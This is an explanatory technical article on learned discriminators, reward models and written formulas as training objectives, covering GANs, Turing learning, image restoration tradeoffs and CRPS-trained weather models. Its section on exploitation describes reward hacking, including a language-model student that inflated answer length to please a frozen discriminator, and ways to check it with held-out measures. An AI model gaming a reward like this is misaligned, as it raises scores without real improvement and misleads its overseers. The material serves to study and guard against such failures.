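# Learned discriminators as training objectives: how they are exploited, overfit and fail to transfer, compared with fixed metrics

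## Three kinds of training objective: written, frozen and co-trained

A training objective is a number that measures how good a machine-learning model's outputs are. Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to improve that score. The score is usually called a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. People often write the scoring rule themselves. The standard example is squared error, which is the square of the difference between the model's prediction and the correct value. In other cases the score comes from a second neural network that has learned to grade from examples. This network can score qualities that nobody has a formula for, such as whether a photograph looks real or whether an answer is helpful. It can also be wrong in ways that its makers never wrote down, and training may push a model towards those errors before anyone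 notices.

Below, "the generator" means the model being trained, whether it produces images, text or motion. A "written formula" is an objective with no trained parts, and a "learned judge" is any trained network whose score is used as an objective.

### Following a score by gradient or by reward

The usual way to improve a score is to follow its gradient. For each parameter, the computer works out how much the score would change if that parameter rose slightly, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that improves the score. This requires every calculation between the parameters and the score to be smooth. Image generators meet this requirement because a slightly redder pixel slightly shifts a judge's score, and the computer can trace that shift back through the judge and into the generator.

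The score's gradient cannot pass back through text to the language model that wrote it, because the model writes by sampling tokens (words or pieces of words), and no token lies halfway between "yes" and "no". Developers therefore use reinforcement learning, which needs only the score and not its gradient. The model, now called a policy, takes actions and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more probable.

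GRPO, a training method common in recent work, needs only the relative scores of answers to the same prompt. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026), the language model being trained wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a judge scored them. The algorithm subtracted the group's average from each score, divided by the group's spread, and raised the probability of the answers that scored above average. Adding a thousand points to every answer's score for a given prompt would therefore change nothing.

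### The generator and the discriminator

A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell real examples from a generator's outputs, and its score then trains the generator. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. The police study the latest forgeries next to genuine banknotes, the counterfeiters fix whatever the police caught, and the cycle repeats.

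Each pass of the training loop draws a new batch of real photographs and a new batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator to score the real ones higher. It then holds the discriminator fixed and adjusts the generator so that the generated images score higher. In theory, with networks of unlimited capacity, the loop ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

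Training two networks together requires choosing how often to update each one. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per generator step, the option that requires the least computation. They advised against training the discriminator to completion each time, partly because of the computation required and partly because it would overfit on a finite set of examples. They also warned that a generator trained for too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse into producing nearly the same output over and over.

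### Sorting objectives by two questions

A training objective can be a written formula, a frozen learned judge or a co-trained one. A frozen judge is trained before the generator starts to train against it, and its parameters then stay fixed. A co-trained judge keeps learning from the generator's current outputs. Most examples can be classified by whether the score compares an output with one paired target or with a whole body of examples, and by whether the scorer changes while the generator trains.

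| Objective | What it compares an output with | Does the scorer change? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | One paired target | No | Written formula |
| Programmed checker (unit tests, an answer key) | The tests or the known answer for that task | No | Written formula |
| Fréchet distance (FID) | A whole body of real images | No | Frozen judge |
| Reward model | No target; its standard comes from many past preferences | Usually not | Frozen judge |
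| Language-model judge | Written instructions, sometimes a reference answer | Usually not | Frozen judge |
| Discriminator | A whole body of real examples | Usually | Co-trained judge |

The Fréchet distance is a written formula, but it compares features that a trained image network called Inception extracts from real and generated pictures. It misses any difference those features don't capture, so it belongs with the frozen judges. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. In the standard recipe, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, developers fit the reward model to human comparisons and then train a language model to maximise its score. A language-model judge replaces the human comparisons with another model's judgements. Wang and colleagues point out that this passes on that model's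 blind spots.

The word "usually" in the second-to-last column matters because a discriminator's design doesn't force it to keep learning. Developers can freeze a discriminator and use it as a reward model, or resume training a reward model and use it as a discriminator. Whether a network counts as frozen or co-trained therefore depends on how they use it.

When a model is trained on paired targets and several answers are acceptable, it minimizes squared error by producing their average, which may not itself be acceptable. If the target is instead a body of examples, no single output has to match a specific example, but the outputs as a group should be as varied as the real ones.

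Whether the judge enforces that variety depends on whether it is frozen or updated alongside the generator. A frozen reward model gives an answer the same score the thousandth time as the first, so if nothing else restrains the generator, its best strategy is to repeat the highest-scoring answer. An up-to-date discriminator's ideal score instead reflects how much more common an output is among the real examples than among the generator's. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a teacher model gives answer A to a prompt 80 percent of the time and answer B the rest of the time, while its student does the reverse. The ideal discriminator then scores A far above B. The gap shrinks as the student moves towards A and reaches zero when the student also gives A 80 percent of the time, so the student is not pushed to favour A more than the teacher does. The drawback is that the student's objective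 changes with every update.

### Origins

The idea appeared independently at least twice. *A Coevolutionary Approach to Learn Animal Behavior Through Controlled Interaction* (Li, Gauci and Groß, July 2013) presented a method for inferring how an animal behaves without first choosing a measure of behavioural similarity. The animal was simulated, and its speed depended on the light around it. One population of programs modelled the animal, and another classified recordings as animal or model. The method improved the programs by evolution instead of gradients. A model's fitness was the number of classifiers, out of 100, that classified it as the animal, and the fittest programs survived to recombine and mutate.

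The classifiers could also control the light, which helped evolution recover more of the four numbers that governed the animal's behaviour. When the light changed at random, evolution recovered only two. Random light almost never produced the sequences in which the other two had any effect, so the classifiers had little chance to observe errors in them. When the classifiers controlled the light, evolution recovered all four reasonably accurately.

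*Turing learning* (Li, Gauci and Groß, 2016) extended the method to swarms of robots and gave it its name. Li and colleagues also argued against written formulas by proving that, for the two swarm behaviours they studied, the best solution under a predefined metric was not the behaviour that had produced the data. By then Goodfellow and colleagues had published generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train both the generator and the discriminator by gradient descent. Li and colleagues regarded GANs as an independent invention of essentially the same idea.

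*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the discriminator to behaviour. The policy learns from an expert's recorded movements, and the discriminator scores how closely each pair of situation and action resembles the expert's. Behavioural cloning, the simpler alternative, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each situation. Small errors then lead the model into situations the expert never met, where it makes larger ones. On a simulated humanoid, cloning never exceeded 60 percent of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert with every size of dataset. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. The adversarial policies also needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

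### Where discriminators are in use now

Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, have replaced pure GANs as the leading image generators, according to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, a survey by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026). They train by regression, which is more stable. But sampling from a diffusion model can take dozens or hundreds of passes through a large network. Developers therefore distil it, training a student model to reach similar results in a few passes, and this has brought discriminators back into use. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that FLUX Schnell, a released image generator, owes its speed to distillation with a discriminator, going by its public description.

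A discriminator built on a "frozen" model can still be co-trained. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes it as common practice to freeze a copy of a diffusion model, use it to extract features, and train small scoring networks, or heads, on top. Most of this discriminator stays fixed, but it is co-trained because its heads change during training. A single objective can also combine co-trained and written parts. In *NitroFusion2*, Chen and Song (2026) train a student to make images in one or two steps, using an objective that adds scores from trainable heads to a squared error against reference images, which is given a small weight.

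Researchers use discriminators to train language models because companies sell a model's answers but keep its internal probabilities private, so a student model has only text to learn from. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to separate the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat from those of a smaller student, and used its score as the student's reward. Others have applied similar discriminators to reasoning. The discriminator in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) scores a chain of reasoning slice by slice, while the critic in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) learns to separate a model's answers from an expert's. *TAD* (2026) applies the approach to robot control.

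### Exploitation, overfitting and failure to transfer

At least three different faults can produce a high score and a poor result, but people often say only that the learned judge "broke."

Exploitation, also called reward hacking, means raising the judge's score without improving what the score was meant to measure, or while making it worse. When Chi and colleagues froze their discriminator before training a student against it, the student began writing answers far longer than the teacher's within about 300 steps. Written formulas can also be exploited. For example, a checker that scores only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation.

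A judge overfits when it fits its training examples so closely that its verdicts on other examples become unreliable. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found that replaying expert recordings to their policies brought little benefit. They suspected something like overfitting, with the discriminator giving those particular recordings undeservedly high rewards. Squared error cannot fail in this way because it has no parameters to fit.

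A learned discriminator fails to transfer when it works in the setting where it was trained but not in another. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) describes an image critic that receives its features through a fixed random mixing. Replacing that mixing with a new one reduced the gap between the critic's scores for real and generated images from about 5 to about 0.

These faults can produce similar symptoms. Li and colleagues ran that test because image quality was slowly declining. The decline resembled overfitting, but the standard remedies for overfitting barely helped, whereas drawing a new mixing at intervals during training did help.

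### Limiting and checking the optimisation

A common restraint on exploitation is to keep the policy close to where it started. This needs a measure of distance between two probability distributions, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Draw samples from one distribution, take the logarithm of how much more probable each sample is under that distribution than under the other, and average. The result is zero when the two are equal. It also depends on which distribution supplies the samples. Suppose that real images are half cats and half dogs, and that a generator makes perfect cats and no dogs. Each generated cat is twice as probable under the generator as in the data, so the divergence measured from the generator's side is log 2, about 0.69. Measured from the data's side it is infinite, because the generator gives dogs a probability of zero. (Dive into Deep Learning's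 *Generative Adversarial Networks*, a textbook chapter, works through an abstract version of this case.)

In reinforcement learning on language models, the quantity to maximise is then typically

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model),

where the reference is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets how much drift is tolerable. The penalty does not repair the judge. It only limits how far the policy can travel towards the judge's errors, and it limits honest improvement along with them. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, make this complaint about image generators.

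Telling improvement from exploitation requires a held-out measure, one that plays no part in training. Mao and colleagues used human ratings. An earlier method had trained an image generator to score highly on PickScore, a model of human preferences, and raters found the image quality lower than before that training. In imitation learning, Orsini and colleagues trained policies on a discriminator's score and evaluated them by the environment's own reward, which the policies never received. A discriminator can also serve as the held-out measure, as long as nothing is trained on it. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) measures how reliably classifiers can tell a student model's answers from its teacher's, with 50 percent accuracy being chance. It uses several families of classifier, since one classifier's failure may only mean that it is weak.

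A measure can also stop being held out without anyone training on it. Chi and colleagues evaluated their students with scores from another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, and also used those scores to choose which saved version of each student to report, after ruling out versions whose answers were too long. This selection inflates the reported scores somewhat. Their human comparisons are better evidence, and in almost every pairing annotators preferred the adversarially trained student more than half the time.

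## How squared error favours the average

Squared error is lowest at the average of the possible answers, as noted above, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a model sees an input y and has to predict a quantity X that the input does not fully determine. If it outputs the number a, its expected squared error is

E[(X − a)² | y] = Var(X | y) + (E[X | y] − a)².

The first term is the variance of X among all the cases that share the input y, and no choice of a changes it. The second term is zero when a equals E[X | y], the average of X over those same cases, which statisticians call the conditional mean. (To derive the formula, write X − a as the sum of X − E[X | y] and E[X | y] − a, then square it. The cross term drops out because X − E[X | y] averages to zero.)

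If a target is +1 or −1 with equal chance and the input gives no clue which, predicting 0 always gives a squared error of 1. Predicting +1 gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2, and predicting −1 or guessing at random between the two has the same average. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is therefore a value that never occurs. In general, a model that answers with a random draw from the true distribution has an expected squared error of twice the variance, double that of predicting the mean, because its own randomness adds as much error as the target's.

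A larger model or more data would not change this, since the formula holds for any predictor. More information in the input would change it, because if the input determined the target value, the conditional mean would equal that value.

### Inferring a controller from movement alone

In their 2016 study of Turing learning, Li and colleagues tried to recover the controller used by a swarm of robots from recordings of their movements, without the sensor readings that determine each robot's wheel speeds. The robots were small and two-wheeled, each with a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. The controller consists of four numbers: a left and a right wheel speed for when nothing is ahead, and another pair for when a robot is. Speeds run from −1, full reverse, to 1. With nothing ahead, the true speeds were −0.7 and −1.0, which make the robot back round in a circle.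 With a robot ahead, they were 1.0 and −1.0, which make it spin on the spot. Robots that follow these rules gather into a single cluster.

Turing learning evolves 100 candidate robot controllers, called models, alongside 100 classifiers. In each generation, every model controls a replica robot that moves among ten genuine ones in a simulator, and the program records the forward and turning speeds of all eleven for ten seconds. Each classifier is a small neural network with 46 parameters that labels each robot's recording separately as genuine or counterfeit.

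A model's reward is again the share of classifiers it passes. A classifier's reward is the average of two rates: the share of genuine recordings it labels genuine, and the share of counterfeits it labels counterfeit. Averaging the rates matters because each generation has ten genuine recordings for every counterfeit. A classifier that labelled everything genuine would be right ten times out of eleven, but its reward would be only 0.5. Each run lasted 1,000 generations.

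For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the same evolutionary search on the models alone, with a written formula as the objective. At each moment the formula took the difference between the replica's speeds and those of each genuine robot, squared it, and added up the results. This is the formula that they proved to have the wrong optimum, and the argument is short. Let Y be a genuine robot's speed at some moment and X the replica's. Each has another robot ahead with the same probability, but independently of the other. It follows that

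E[(X − Y)²] = Var(X) + Var(Y) + (E[X] − E[Y])².

The model cannot change Var(Y). It minimises the rest of the expected error by reducing Var(X) to zero and matching the average, which means moving at one constant speed whatever the sensor detects. Li and colleagues reach the same result by setting partial derivatives to zero. The true controller varies as much as the genuine robots do, so its expected error is 2 Var(Y), twice that of the constant-speed model.

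The simulation matched the theorem closely. The robots had nothing ahead 91.2 percent of the time and another robot ahead the remaining 8.8 percent, so the weighted mean of the left wheel's two speeds is 0.912 × (−0.7) + 0.088 × 1.0, or about −0.55. Over 30 runs, least squares settled near −0.54 for the left wheel in both situations. It recovered the right wheel's speed only because that speed is −1.0 in both situations, so averaging doesn't change it. The resulting controller does not respond to other robots.

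Turing learning, also over 30 runs, had an average error of 0.01 in both wheel speeds when the robot's view was empty, and of 0.07 (left) and 0.06 (right) when another robot was ahead. Least squares was off by about 1.5 on the left wheel's speed when a robot was ahead. Small errors in a controller can still change what a swarm does, so Li and colleagues ran each of the 30 inferred controllers on a swarm of 50 simulated robots. Every swarm gathered, and none ended up significantly more or less dispersed than a swarm with the original controller. On a second behaviour, in which robots push objects into a cluster, the average errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. Li and colleagues also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated controllers, and for more than 89 percent of them the error averaged over the four speeds was below 0.05.

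The physical test used eight genuine robots, two replicas and an overhead camera. Ten runs of 100 generations, each about five hours long, gave average errors between 0.01 and 0.08. Li and colleagues then loaded the median of the ten inferred controllers into 40 physical robots, which gathered much as they did with the original controller. However, the physical runs limited every speed to between −1 and 1, and three of the four true values lie at the ends of that range, which probably made them easier to find. Li and colleagues make the same point about another parameter in the study, whose true value lay at the edge of its range.

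The theorem assumes that the replica's sensor readings are uncorrelated with those of the genuine robots at every step, that the true speeds differ between the two situations, and that both situations occur. In an extension to probabilities that change over time, the optimum is still wrong, but the two inferred speeds can differ.

Squared error does not have this problem when the sensor readings are available, because least squares can then fit each situation separately, and the conditional mean in each is the true speed. The theorem also does not guarantee that classifiers will lead evolution to the right answer. The evidence for that is experimental, and the classifiers did less well when Li and colleagues later tried them on a wide range of other controllers. Least squares was the only written formula they compared, so other formulas are not ruled out. A formula that checked how often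 each speed occurs, rather than matching speeds moment by moment, could easily distinguish a robot that switches between −0.7 and 1.0 from one that holds steady at −0.55.

### Accuracy against realism

Restoring a damaged photograph raises the same difficulty in many more dimensions. A noisy or low-resolution picture is compatible with many sharp originals whose edges lie in slightly different places, and the average of those originals is blurry. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) distinguished two goals of restoration, low distortion and high perceptual quality. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between a restored image and its original. Perceptual quality is how close the distribution of restored images is to that of natural images, regardless of whether any particular image matches its original.

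Perceptual quality in this sense is what an ideal discriminator would measure. Show the best possible classifier one image, equally likely to be natural or restored, and its chance of labelling it correctly is

½ + ½ × (total variation distance).

The total variation distance is a divergence that runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

Changing the distortion measure does not necessarily remove the conflict. A measure that assigns an error of 1 to any wrong answer and 0 to the right one avoids averaging, because the best strategy is to choose the most probable value. Suppose, however, that the true value is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and that the observer sees it with added Gaussian noise of variance 1. Even when the observation is exactly 0, the values −1 and 1 each have a probability of about 0.35, against 0.29 for 0.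 The estimator therefore never outputs 0, although a fifth of the true values are 0. Blau and Michaeli found the same effect in a set of handwritten digit images that included some blanks. As the noise increased, minimising squared error gave blurrier digits, while choosing the most probable image gave more and more blanks.

They then proved that the problem is general. When the damage destroys information, no measure of distortion can guarantee that its best estimator reproduces the true distribution and still does so when the problem changes slightly. Each level of distortion also limits how realistic the outputs can be, and an algorithm at that limit can improve realism or accuracy only by making the other worse.

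For squared error the cost has a ceiling. Perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error, because a random draw from the possible originals achieves it at exactly that price, as in the example of +1 and −1. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the whole curve for one measure of realism, the Wasserstein-2 distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. If the estimator with the lowest squared error has error D* and lies at distance P* from the true distribution, the lowest error possible at a smaller distance P is

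D(P) = D* + (P* − P)².

For the target of +1 or −1, both D* and P* equal 1, so the squared error is 2 at perfect realism and 1.25 halfway, at P = 0.5. Freirich and colleagues show that averaging the outputs of the two extreme estimators gives an optimal one in between. Here, that estimator outputs +0.5 or −0.5 at random. Neither value occurs in the data, so an estimator can lie on the optimal curve and still never produce a realistic output.

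Perfect realism often doesn't require doubling the squared error. Suppose the signal and the noise both follow a standard normal distribution. The estimate with the lowest squared error is half the observation, with an error of 0.5, while random draws from the possible signals given the observation have an error of 1. Multiplying the observation by 0.71 instead of 0.5 gives outputs with the same spread as the signal, at an error of 0.59. Freirich and colleagues conclude that random draws are often not the best way to achieve perfect realism.

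### Adding an adversarial term

Developers can choose a point between accuracy and realism by adding the two kinds of objective together:

generator's loss = squared error + λ × adversarial loss.

The weight λ on the discriminator's adversarial loss sets how much realism counts. Blau and Michaeli trained denoisers on heavily corrupted images of digits, with λ between 0 and 0.3. With λ at zero, the denoiser's output was very close to the blurry average. As λ rose, the digits became sharper and their squared error grew. One denoiser had the same squared error as choosing the most probable image, but its images were far more realistic.

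That experiment measured realism by the final loss of the discriminator that had trained each denoiser, so the measure wasn't held out. Blau and Michaeli's comparison of 16 published algorithms for enlarging images is better evidence because they measured realism with NIQE, a formula based on the statistics of natural images. No algorithm combined the lowest distortion with the best realism. The most realistic ones had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate, or nearly double the squared error.

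A sharp restoration must include details that the damaged image does not contain, and some will be wrong. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) call these errors hallucinations, meaning realistic features that are absent from the original. They use a stricter definition of perfect realism, under which the restorations of each damaged image must be distributed like the originals that could have produced it. Rescaling the observation, as in the example above, does not meet this standard because it gives only one answer per observation. Given the damaged image, a restoration that does meet it is an independent draw from the same distribution as the original.

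Cohen and colleagues prove that the uncertainty of such a restoration's error is at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem. They measure both by entropy power, which for a one-dimensional Gaussian is the variance. In their tests on filling in missing parts of images, the algorithms with more realistic output also invented more detail and strayed further from the originals. This matters for some uses, such as medical scans, where a doctor can mistake an invented detail for a finding, while blur at least shows where information is missing.

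### Written formulas that reward the right spread

Blau and Michaeli's theorems cover every formula that scores a single output against its target, but not a formula that scores several outputs together. Weather forecasters already work with several outputs. They run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same day, and judge it by whether its spread matches the real uncertainty. One common measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

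CRPS = E|x − y| − ½ E|x − x′|.

The outcome is y, and x and x′ are two independent forecasts from the same model. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards disagreement between forecasts. For the target of +1 or −1, a model that always answers 0 scores 1, and so does one that always answers +1. A model that answers +1 half the time and −1 the other half is also off by 1 on average, but the second term subtracts ½ for its spread, giving it a better score of ½. A model that spreads its answers too far, to +2 or −2, scores 1.

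CRPS is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. It is strictly proper for forecasts of a single number, so every other distribution has a worse expected score. Calculating the credit for spread requires at least two forecasts. With only one, CRPS reduces to the absolute error, as *FourCastNet 3* (2025) notes.

CRPS would also have ranked the robot controllers correctly. For the left wheel, the true pair of speeds has an expected score of about 0.14, against 0.27 for the constant speed that least squares favours (lower is better). The fact that Turing learning outperformed least squares is therefore not evidence that a learned discriminator was necessary.

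Squared error causes the same problem in weather forecasting as in image restoration. A forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the storm where it was and once for predicting it where it wasn't, so a model can lower its error by smoothing the storm away. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, compared two models from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with largely the same architecture. The one trained on squared error lost fine detail as it forecast further ahead. The other received random noise as an extra input and was trained on a close variant of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and its individual forecasts showed no visible blurring even ten days ahead.

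Its ensemble also beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables, often by 5 to 20 percent, but did worse high in the atmosphere. Lang and colleagues blame the low weight their loss gave those levels. ECMWF put the ensemble into daily operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025), and a second version replaced it on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, *AIFS ENS 2.0*).

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) trained Google DeepMind's FGN on CRPS with only two forecasts per training example. With the usual correction for small ensembles, the score is zero if the outcome falls between the two forecasts, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. The model can't exploit this by placing one forecast very high and the other very low, because it draws the two independently. If it spreads them too widely, both often land far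 from the outcome on the same side.

Alet and colleagues found that FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast, the leading earlier model, on 99.9 percent of the combinations of variable, altitude and forecast time they tested. The average improvement was 6.5 percent. FGN also avoided the loss of fine detail seen in blurry forecasts. It is a much larger model than GenCast, but a stripped-down version still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

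These models compute CRPS separately at each location, so the loss doesn't penalise forecasts that are inconsistent between locations. Suppose two neighbouring towns always have the same weather, stormy or clear with equal chance. A model that draws each town's weather independently gets the best possible expected CRPS in both, even though half its forecasts put a storm over one town and clear sky over the other.

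Alet and colleagues think the design of the weather model FGN makes its forecasts for neighbouring places vary together. All the randomness in a forecast of 87 million numbers comes from one list of 32 random numbers, which the model applies everywhere, so it can hardly change the forecast for one town without changing its neighbour's. FGN beat GenCast by about 8 percent on tests that pooled the forecasts over whole regions. However, some of its forecasts contained faint honeycomb patterns, possibly because the design makes neighbouring points vary together too closely.

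Another remedy is to extend the formula. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) splits each weather map into coarse and fine components and scores them separately. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) compares twelve losses on small, low-resolution models. Plain CRPS and a score that treated the whole map as one object both controlled fine-scale variation poorly, while scoring the scales separately gave much more realistic maps. The weights given to each scale and variable mattered at least as much as the choice of formula. ECMWF's operational ensemble now uses a multi-scale loss of this kind.

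The remaining error tends to be too much fine-scale variation rather than blur. In an early version of AIFS-CRPS, this excess grew as the forecast went on. Its designers corrected this by removing fine detail from the previous state at each step. FGN also has a slight excess in some variables.

How much of the success is due to CRPS is less certain. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that CRPS training gave more accurate forecasts than diffusion models in its tests. But *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) reports leading results from one architecture whether it was trained with CRPS, diffusion or stochastic interpolants, a method related to diffusion.

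The last two minimise squared error and still produce sharp forecasts, because the network predicts the average direction of one small step in a random process rather than the forecast itself. Many such steps together recreate the full range of outcomes. The bias towards the average therefore harms a model's results only when the predicted average is used as the forecast.

With written formulas, people must still decide in advance which relationships to score, such as those between neighbouring towns or between coarse and fine scales, and how much each should count. A discriminator that sees the whole map can, in principle, learn from examples which relationships the generator gets wrong.

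## How a discriminator's verdict becomes a loss

A discriminator learns which relationships a generator gets wrong from examples of real and generated outputs, using a loss that rewards telling them apart. The original loss was cross-entropy, which is standard for training classifiers.

### One round of training

In the procedure that Goodfellow and colleagues set out, the generator turns a batch of random numbers into images, and the program draws an equal number of real photographs. For each image x, the discriminator computes a raw score s, known as the logit, which can be any number. It then converts the logit into an estimated probability that the image is real:

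D(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A logit of 0 corresponds to 50 percent and a logit of 2 to about 88 percent. The program moves the discriminator's parameters a small step in the direction that raises

V = (average of log D over the real images) + (average of log(1 − D) over the generated images).

Reversing the sign of V gives the cross-entropy loss. On a real photograph, the discriminator's loss is 0.11 if it outputs 0.9, 0.69 if it outputs 0.5 and 4.6 if it outputs 0.01, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for an uncertain output.

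To update the generator, the program makes new images, holds the discriminator fixed and backpropagates the gradient through it to the generator's parameters. This step uses no real photographs, so the generator learns about them only through the discriminator.

### The ideal discriminator

Suppose that the generator stops changing and that the discriminator has unlimited capacity, data and time. Let p(x) be the probability of an output x among the real examples and q(x) its probability among the generated ones. Then x contributes

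p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

to V. An unlimited discriminator can choose D(x) separately for every x, so it can maximise each contribution on its own. The slope with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which is zero when

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

D*(x) is the fraction of the copies of x that are real in an even mixture of real and generated examples. Its logit, log(D*(x)/(1 − D*(x))), simplifies to log(p(x)/q(x)), the logarithm of the ratio of the real density to the generated density.

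In the two-answer example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives answers A and B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the student with 0.2 and 0.8. D* is therefore 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The logits are log 4 and −log 4, which differ by log 16, or about 2.77. None of these numbers depends on whether A is a good answer, so A would still score 0.8 if it were an error the teacher often made.

Putting D* back into V shows what the generator faces. Let m be the even mixture (p + q)/2. Then p/(p + q) is half of p/m, and q/(p + q) is half of q/m. The two halves contribute −2 log 2, or −log 4, and the rest is a pair of KL divergences:

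V = −log 4 + KL(p ‖ m) + KL(q ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 JS(p, q).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their mixture, m. In the example, m is (0.5, 0.5) and each KL divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is also the ideal discriminator's advantage over guessing. The ideal discriminator's average loss is 0.50 per example, which is 0.19 lower than the 0.69 from answering 0.5 every time.

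The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0, when the distributions are equal, to log 2 (about 0.69), when they do not overlap, so it stays finite even where a KL divergence may be infinite. For the generator that makes perfect cats and no dogs, KL(data ‖ generator) is infinite, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum after every update and the updates change the generator's distribution directly, in small enough steps. Real training updates a network's parameters instead, which the proof does not cover. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a primer, also limits the Jensen–Shannon result to the idealised setting.

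### Variants of the loss

The derivation assumes that the generator minimises the same V that the discriminator maximises, so the generator minimises the average of log(1 − D) over its own images. This minimax loss works badly early in training, when the discriminator easily rejects crude images, because its slope with respect to the logit has size D. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 1 percent chance of being real, the slope is only 0.01, so the worst images produce the weakest correction. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended minimising −log D instead. This non-saturating loss pushes the logit in the same direction, but its slope has size 1 − D, which is 0.99 for the same image.

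The change also alters what the generator optimises. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that, with an ideal discriminator, one step on the non-saturating loss follows the gradient of

KL(q ‖ p) − 2 JS(p, q).

The minus sign means that the second term pushes the distributions apart. The first term penalises unrealistic images heavily but penalises leaving out real ones only lightly, and it is 0.69 for the cats-only generator. Arjovsky and Bottou argue that this is why GANs tend to produce convincing images but leave out parts of the data. In *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016) treated the same loss as an approximation to a different divergence and reached a similar conclusion by fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence gave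 a wide curve over both peaks, while minimising the divergence they matched to the non-saturating loss gave a narrow curve over the higher peak.

Arjovsky and Bottou also identified a deeper problem in the geometry of images. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can only produce images on a thin surface, of at most 100 dimensions, within the space of all possible pixel values. Real photographs probably also occupy a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over a substantial area, so a perfect discriminator exists, and its output is flat almost everywhere on both. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then stays at log 2 even if the surfaces nearly touch. In experiments with a frozen generator, the minimax gradient shrank rapidly as a new discriminator trained, in one case by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates. The non-saturating gradient grew larger and noisier,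 and following it made the images worse.

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the flatness with two parallel lines a distance θ apart, one made up of real points and the other of generated points. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, so it does not change as the lines get closer. The Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to reproduce the other, is θ.

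To estimate that distance, they replaced the discriminator with a critic, which gives each image an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The critic maximises the difference between its average scores on real and generated images, real minus generated, but its score may not change faster than the image does. This limit stops it from increasing the difference indefinitely by multiplying all its scores. For the parallel lines, the largest difference the critic can reach is θ, which shrinks steadily as the generated line approaches the real one.

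Arjovsky and colleagues limited the critic's slope by clipping each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, a method they called terrible. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, which increases the critic's loss whenever its slope differs from 1 at points between real and generated images.

The new loss worked well, but probably not for the reason that inspired it. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) calculated the exact Wasserstein distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 small images, which was 41.21. After 300,000 updates, critics trained with the gradient penalty gave estimates of about a tenth of that. In ordinary training, a critic typically gets no more than ten updates before the generator's next update.

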